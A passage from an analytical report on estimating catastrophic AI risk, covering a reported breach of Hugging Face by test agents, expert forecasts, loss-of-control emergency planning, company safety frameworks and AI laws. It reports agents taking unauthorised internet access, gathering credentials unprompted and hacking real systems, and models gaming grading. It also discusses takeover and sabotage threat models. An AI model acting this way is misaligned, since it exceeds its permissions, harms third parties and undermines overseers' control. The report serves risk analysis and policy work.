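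The second quantity is much harder to estimate. No precursor has become a catastrophe, so the analyst can calculate only an upper limit. If none of n similar, independent incidents has led to disaster, she can be 95 per cent confident that the chance per incident is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The answer depends almost entirely on what she counts:

| What counts as a precursor | Number | Upper limit on the chance per incident |
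|---|---|---|
| Breaches that the companies had disclosed by September, as Cross counts them | 5 | 45% |
| Organisations that OpenAI has notified of possible effects, as Tom's Guide reports | Over 100 | About 3% |
| Possible security incidents under investigation | At least 10,000 | About 0.03% |

The last row uses the low end of the "tens of thousands" of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Even the middle row is too reassuring, because many of these events came from the same few models, so they are far from independent, and because next year's models will be more capable. An event's classification can also change later. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first saw the breach mainly as a security problem and only later as a case of models adopting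 strategies that nobody had intended.

The incidents are more informative about individual steps in Carlsmith's chain. His argument depends on the idea that planning systems will gather power because power helps with almost any goal. The agents that collected credentials for the group did this on a small scale, although nobody had told them to. This makes step 3 more believable, but the damage was far less than the trillion dollars in step 4.

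Carlsmith gave step 4 a 35 per cent chance of being false, partly because he expected several smaller failures first and thought the world might respond well enough to prevent the large one. The response so far has been mixed. OpenAI isolated the model most responsible, paused its largest training run of that kind and expanded its monitoring. Yet one of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, nearly eight weeks before the security alert that exposed the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

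### How experts read the same evidence

Experts disagree about whether the danger is a few years away or largely a matter of poor security. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The agents that breached Hugging Face did something similar.

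According to Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she described it as a major warning shot and possibly the last. Her "50%" is a measure of how far she thinks AI systems have come towards takeover, not of how likely takeover is. Someone could agree that they are halfway there and still think people will stop them from going further.

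Others see a more ordinary failure. In IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, company staff say that researchers had given the models offensive goals and reduced their safeguards, which is far from normal use. One called the episodes "not evil AI", only AI without the right rules. IBM sells AI systems to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in treating the problem as manageable. But Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* reports that critics of the industry also blame security lapses at the companies.

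Both sides can accept every fact in the investigation and still draw different conclusions. Suppose two people each start with a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of an eventual takeover, and both think that if a takeover is going to happen, there is a 90 per cent chance of an incident like this one beforehand. The first thinks such an incident is also 50 per cent likely in a world that never suffers a takeover, because companies make mistakes with new technology, so she should raise her estimate to 17 per cent. The second puts that likelihood at only 10 per cent, so he should raise his estimate to 50 per cent.

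Christiano's reported remark includes no number, and "takeover" need not mean the permanent disempowerment in Carlsmith's fifth step. Even so, the gap between him and other forecasters is large. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only a 0.3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, though a takeover might kill far fewer people. Part of the disagreement should become clearer soon, because the forecast covers only three years. If no takeover occurs by the end of 2029, that will count much more against someone who thought it 80 per cent likely than against someone who thought it 20 per cent likely.

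### Planning for control already lost

Emergency planners can prepare for loss of control before this argument is settled. They assume that an AI system is already acting outside human control and ask who would notice, who would have the authority to act, and what they could do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) recommends this approach for the US government. Loss of control is one of its three scenarios, and it draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing.

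RAND tests such decisions with people in its Day After AGI exercises, which use the same platform as the games about a Chinese campaign described earlier. Participants act as the senior officials of the US National Security Council and have to recommend a response to a sudden crisis involving advanced AI. Such an exercise can show that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, and this finding doesn't depend on how probable the crisis is.

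Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, observes that researchers have written much about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do once it begins. His framework divides that work into response (containing the system and ending the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions so that the damage does not become catastrophic). China has made similar preparations. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI in September 2025.

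Planners also need to agree on when an emergency has begun. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Apollo Research says that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what "loss of control" means in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any warning signs. At level 1, signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that point to the same sign.

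The Hugging Face breach is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it harmed a real company, and similar findings from other tests suggest level 2. If officials link their actions to these levels, they should decide in advance how to classify such cases, because a company under pressure would have a reason to prefer the lower level.

The breach also gives planners a real sequence of events to vary, much as the ministry varied the time needed to restore hospital records. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company could choose that rule without estimating the chance of a takeover, because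 it needed only to decide that pausing for a false alarm would do less harm than responding late to a real one.

Emergency planning and prevention overlap. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. Both measures would have most of their effect before any emergency.

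### When nothing done afterwards helps

Gruetzemacher adopts the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition of loss of control, which includes cases where regaining control is extremely difficult and cases where it is impossible. These are very different events for an emergency planner. Carlsmith imagines an AI system with so many copies of itself that people could remove them all only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Either would be ruinous, but people could still choose to do it, and a country that had prepared to live without the internet for a month would be better able to make that choice.

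If the loss of control is irreversible, a safeguard that starts working afterwards averts nothing. An analyst who assumes permanent disempowerment can therefore conclude that only prevention can help, but not how much to spend on it. That conclusion would be the same whether the yearly chance were 1 in 20 or 1 in 20 million, although the first might justify halting AI development and the second might not justify hiring one more inspector.

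Describing the loss as infinite does not solve the problem, because any safeguard with any chance of working would then be worth any price, and the analyst could not choose between two such safeguards.

The analyst can learn more by starting the scenario earlier, while people can still affect the outcome. Carlsmith gives a 40 per cent chance that, once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, the failure grows into permanent disempowerment. If a response plan cut that to 30 per cent, the total risk would fall from 5.1 to 3.9 per cent. A preventive safeguard that made the trillion-dollar failure a quarter less likely would achieve the same reduction. If the analyst assumed permanent disempowerment from the start, she would give the response plan no value.

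That comparison assumes that the response plan and the safeguard would both work as intended, but evidence for the plan is harder to get. Sienicki and Sienicki note that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure, so whatever defeats prevention could also weaken recovery. RAND's exercises can test whether officials would decide in time, but not whether an AI system would succeed in resisting their decision.

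## What company frameworks and laws require

Developers and legislators have written rules for catastrophic AI risk even though analysts have not agreed on a method for analysing it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Twelve companies have since published safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Most of these rules select dangers by severity. The rules usually express likelihood in words such as "plausible" or "significantly", and almost never as a number.

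### How three companies decide which abilities are dangerous

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an AI ability only if it can describe a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The ability must also be measurable, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework is still the foundation of its approach.

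OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses conditional severity analysis with a plausibility test. A plausible route to disaster qualifies whether its chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. The severity test does exclude some dangers. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. In his article *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that reasoning unconvincing.

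OpenAI sets capability thresholds for each ability. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also requires them during development. OpenAI can apply both levels without estimating how often anyone would carry out such an attack.

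Google DeepMind's wording is closer to PRA. Anterola and colleagues quote the cyber threshold from version 3.0 of the company's framework, dated September 2025. A model crosses the threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on the probability of harm, so applying the threshold literally would require estimating that probability.

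However, the phrase could mean two things. Suppose that "severe" means 1,000 deaths, and that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 (all figures are invented). The additional expected harm is 100 deaths a year. The model is below the threshold if the additional expected harm has to be severe, but above it if the model only has to make a severe attack more likely.

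Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) focuses on changes in the likelihood of catastrophic harm. Under the policy, if a model could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause such harm by using the model or stealing its weights.

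The policy doesn't put a number on "significantly". Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, or 0.4 per cent with far more capable AI and strong safeguards. A company could call that rise of a tenth of a percentage point negligible, but a critic could reply that the risk had grown by a third, adding at least 100 expected deaths a year.

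The strong argument is also only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for known weapons but does not guarantee this. Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This argument compares the chance of a catastrophe if Anthropic pauses alone with the chance if it continues. It may be correct, but the policy doesn't include an estimate of either chance. Anthropic still commits to delaying development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make the strong argument.

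For AI that automates AI research, Anthropic does not estimate the severity or probability of harm. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

### Acting before anyone has shown that a threshold was crossed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for them, but said it could no longer rule this out. In August 2025, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

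From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If the company could not make that case, it treated the model as though it had crossed that threshold.

Such a precaution needs no estimate of the chance of an attack, but it does assume something about the chance, q, that the model is over the threshold. A safeguard breaks even when q equals its cost divided by the harm it would avert if the model were over the threshold. The table gives the break-even values of q for a model that would add $10 billion of expected harm a year if it were over the threshold and unprotected. The $10 billion is the bottom of Righetti's range for biological attacks, and the other figures are invented. Each response is compared with doing nothing.

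| Response | Cost per year | Harm averted if the model is over the threshold | Break-even value of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous questions | $100 million | $5 billion | 2 per cent |
| Access for approved users only | $1 billion | $8 billion | 12.5 per cent |
| No release for a year | $6 billion | $10 billion | 60 per cent |

A company that says "we cannot rule it out" presumably gives the catastrophe a chance of more than 2 per cent, which is enough to justify filters. That statement alone is a poor reason to withhold a model for a year, unless the harm is much larger. If the harm were $100 billion, Righetti's central estimate, and the safeguards averted the same shares of it, all three break-even values would be a tenth as high.

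In the most recent case, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and the views of experts. OpenAI had used similar wording for GPT-5, but the Critical level calls for safeguards during development, which can cost far more than filters on a finished product. To judge whether the response was proportionate, a reader would need to know whether OpenAI thought the chance that Astra had these abilities was 5 or 50 per cent.

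Precaution also becomes less selective as models improve. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian report on the policy change, explains that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one. If no new model can be shown to fall below the threshold, every new model gets the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for automated research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible precaution because a report takes little work, though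 a report alone does not stop sabotage.

The calculation also depends on whether the safeguard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the filters, until April 2026. The filters prevented no harm in those chats, however sound the decision to introduce them was.

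### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

Two models released in April 2026 illustrate the difference a threshold makes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. If the models were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Mythos Preview may well have been better, but the two were close enough that one would expect similar rules to apply to both.

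OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, so its rules required it to have safeguards in place before release. It then made the model widely available. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview. According to Anterola and colleagues, its 2025 policy had described dangerous cyber abilities but left the exact threshold and safeguards undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic kept testing for such abilities, but no result would have required it to act.

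Anthropic had no threshold, unlike OpenAI, but it was stricter in this case and gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. However, it had made no commitment that outsiders could have held it to if it had decided to release the model more widely.

Version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold. Mowshowitz finds this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August 2026 assessment, though he understands the argument that cyber attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so an analysis that starts from this definition can reasonably leave out most cyber crime. Analysts who start from expected harm would have to include it, given the losses that Anterola and colleagues expect from public access to a model like Mythos Preview.

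Anthropic takes a different position in its legislative proposal for regulating the most capable models, which lists offensive cyber operations alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. It chose these four because the potential harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of AI systems in the near term. Severity and plausibility were again among the criteria, but this time Anthropic judged that cyber attacks met them.

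### Risk reports that rate probability in words

Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published periodic Risk Reports on its models. It announced that these would "quantify risk", and the latest has the structure of PRA. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the danger that a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, sabotages work inside an important organisation. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

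Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic then rates the factors in words. For example, it considers severe misalignment that is widespread but undetected "very unlikely", and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" to mean 80 per cent. The chance of misalignment that safeguards fail to contain is then 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2 per cent. Another reader who takes the same words to mean 5 and 50 per cent gets 2.5 per cent, more than twelve times as much, yet both could accept the whole argument without noticing that they disagree.

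The overall rating for this danger rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that its argument alone supported "very low", but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend this correction to account for the chance that an argument is flawed. Without figures, nobody can check whether raising the rating by one step was enough.

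Mowshowitz doubts several of the steps. Anthropic relies heavily on the assumption that its monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved repeatedly. He points out that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He also objects to treating the eight listed routes to disaster as if they covered all the others. This is the problem of the missing row in Kaplan and Garrick's table, and it would remain even if Anthropic used numbers instead of words.

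In the February report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. That does not mean METR thought the risk was high. If Anthropic had claimed a chance below 1 in 10,000, METR could have answered that the evidence supported only 1 in 500, and readers would have known how far apart the two were. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response, so outside review can also improve an argument that gives no numbers.

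Anthropic's critics worry more about who judges the arguments. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy rests on trust, because it is built on "strong arguments" and the company can rewrite it at any time. Anthropic replies that fixed lists of tests and controls go out of date and may miss new dangers. It accepts that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and a designated officer decide, and its board and an independent trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

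### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

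The law addresses likelihood only through the words "foreseeable" and "material". A 1 in 100 yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people would almost certainly count. It is much less clear whether a 1 in a million chance would. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, but they do not have to estimate a probability or set a limit on it.

The single-incident rule excludes a good deal of expected harm, including most high-volume crime such as phishing. Ten thousand frauds of $1 million each would cost $10 billion in total, but each would fall far below the $1 billion threshold.

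New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. A court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable would normally have to consider how likely the harm was and how much it would have cost to prevent. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, with the same thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars. The earlier wording gave probability a larger role, but developers would have had to guess which risks a court would consider unreasonable.

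These legal thresholds are far lower than the companies' own. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California law, but would fall well short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition. Anthropic therefore deals with the statutory definitions in separate documents. OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the new laws.

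California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. How precisely the law binds a company therefore depends on how precisely the company writes its framework. Prosecutors would have something definite to test if a company promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, but not if it promised only to keep risk "acceptable". This gives a cautious legal department good reason to prefer vague wording.

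### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union goes further towards PRA. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories have to model how each serious risk could lead to harm and then estimate its probability and severity.

The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. Signatories may give their estimates as percentages and euros, as a label such as "moderate", or as a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact". A company could therefore meet the requirement to estimate probability with wording like that in Anthropic's Risk Reports.

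Signatories must also decide in advance which risks they will accept, using tiers defined by what a model can do. They may add risk estimates to these tiers. The Code therefore requires an estimate of probability, but allows signatories to base release decisions on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommend something similar, except that they want the estimates to help set the thresholds.

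The Code has already changed which risks OpenAI covers. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber risks and weapons risks. Harmful manipulation overlaps with the persuasion risks that OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier. Every signatory must assess harmful manipulation under the Code, so a company cannot leave it out by adopting a stricter definition of severity.

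### The dispute over publishing numbers

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

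They want companies to state the limit as a probability and a severity. Without a stated limit, a company still decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, but nobody outside can examine that decision. A stated limit would also make it obvious when a company relaxed its standards, which is hard to judge from wording alone. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons to cover AI that can replace scarce human specialists. Mowshowitz thinks that is a reasonable main scenario but worries that other routes to such weapons now get less attention. If Anthropic had published estimates of the risk it allowed before and after the change, readers could have seen whether the new wording was looser.

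The scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. SaferAI also developed the six-step method for estimating AI risk, so it is not a neutral judge of whether companies should use numbers. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so the low scores do not come only from holding a young industry to the standards of an old one.

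The companies' main defence is that the evidence does not yet support precise figures. When Anthropic relaxed its testing rules in 2024, it said the science of evaluating models was too immature to predict how large a safety margin it needed. Independent researchers have had the same problem, as Anterola and colleagues did with biological attacks.

This argument is convincing against a single figure but weaker against a range. The top of Righetti's range for biological harm is 100 times the bottom, yet the range was precise enough to justify buying a safeguard. A company could publish an equally wide range and explain which of its decisions depend on where in that range the true value falls. The range would be much less useful for enforcing a limit, because a company could point to the low end and a regulator to the high end.

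Companies also have more incentive to keep a range private than to publish it, since a published number can embarrass them, frighten customers or help a prosecutor. The European arrangement reduces this problem somewhat, because signatories send their frameworks to the EU AI Office, a regulator that can question the reasoning behind an estimate without making it public. But outside researchers then cannot check the estimate, and most of the errors this report has described in published AI risk models were visible only because someone had published the inputs.
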